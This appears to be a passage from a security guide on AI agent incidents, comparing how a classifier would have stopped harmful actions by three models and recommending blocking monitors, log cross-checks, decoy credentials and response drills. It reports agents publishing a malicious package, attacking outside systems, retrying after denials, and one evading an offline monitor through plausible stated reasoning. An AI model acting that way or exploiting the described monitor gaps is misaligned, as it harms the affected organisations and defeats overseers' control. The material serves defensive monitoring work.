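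| Incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Behaviour after a denial, in a few replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, malicious package | 66% | Often tried a similar action and got another denial |
| Opus 4.7, real company with the fictional target's name | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the company |
| Internal research model, stranger's system | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped the attacks by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but might not have prevented harm in the third incident, which involved a research model. It suggests that the research model's actions looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's classifier is instructed not to block. A company could create a similar gap by configuring its monitor to allow all commits or all package installations because developers need them.

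The three-denial rule makes the differences matter more. If denials were independent, any three consecutive actions by Mythos 5 would have had about a 29% chance of reaching the user, compared with about 1 in 2,900 for the research model. Real denials probably cluster around the riskiest steps, so these estimates are rough.

The percentages come from actions that agents took with no monitor blocking them. In live use, an early denial could have changed the agent's later actions. The percentages also give every action the same weight, although one successful upload can do more damage than a hundred failed attempts to open an email account. The denial rate on harmful actions alone would be more useful to a team choosing a monitor.

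The cyber classifiers in Anthropic's public products did better. Even when they scored only the model's actions, not the prompt, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic leaves them off in hacking tests because they would flag so much of the intended work.

Anthropic also says its new blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably. It built them after the incidents to detect this kind of escape, so the old transcripts are a fairly easy test for them. An offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, missed one of the three cases because it accepted the model's stated reasoning.

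### Blocking, checking and responding

A team with limited time should start with controls that block an action before it runs, because an alert can't make a published password secret again. Since the incidents, Anthropic has used a classifier in its own tests that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Its computing clusters also block all outbound traffic by default. The UK's AISI added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

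The monitor needs a description of what the agent may do. Anthropic asks outside testers to give their monitors the scope of the exercise. For the date agent, the scope might allow edits to the export module and replies to the bug report, and forbid new packages and changes to the agent's own settings.

Blocking has to stay on because agents may keep attempting forbidden calls. When Cartagena and Teixeira used software to block these calls and remove personal data from tool results, all six models included less of that data in their answers. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a reduction smaller than about 10 percentage points.

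The team can next compare independent records, checking the agent's account of its work against its tool calls, the tool calls against a network log from a separate machine, and the registry's list of releases against the releases people approved. An outside connection with no matching tool call may come from code in a package. An unapproved release needs investigation even if the transcript looks harmless.

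Decoy credentials can then catch some of the thefts that get past both. The team puts a fake publishing token and a fake database password on the agent's machine, in places where real ones are common, and sets an alert for any attempt to use them. Reading them should not trigger the alert, since an agent may open the file during an ordinary search of the project.

No legitimate task needs a decoy, so false alarms should be very rare. If three of the ten bad sessions in a million led to the use of a decoy, the team would get three alerts worth investigating at once, without 10,000 others to sort through. This method would miss the other seven. It would also miss leaked documents and any thief who never tries the stolen password.

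The team should rehearse its response, including how to cut off access. It should list every credential the agent's machine can reach, name someone who can revoke each one, and time how long it takes to revoke them all. The drill should isolate the machine before revoking any credentials, because some of the 2026 worms deleted files when a stolen token stopped working.

For packages, the team can publish a harmless test release, withdraw it, and practise warning its users. Withdrawal stops new installations but doesn't remove existing copies. When PyPI removed the Mythos 5 package, 15 systems had already run it. The warning therefore has to include the bad versions, a safe version, and the credentials users need to replace.

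Finding the right people to warn can be slow. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one three days later. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted. Before running the drill, the team should have current security contacts for its registry, its code host and the main projects that depend on its packages.
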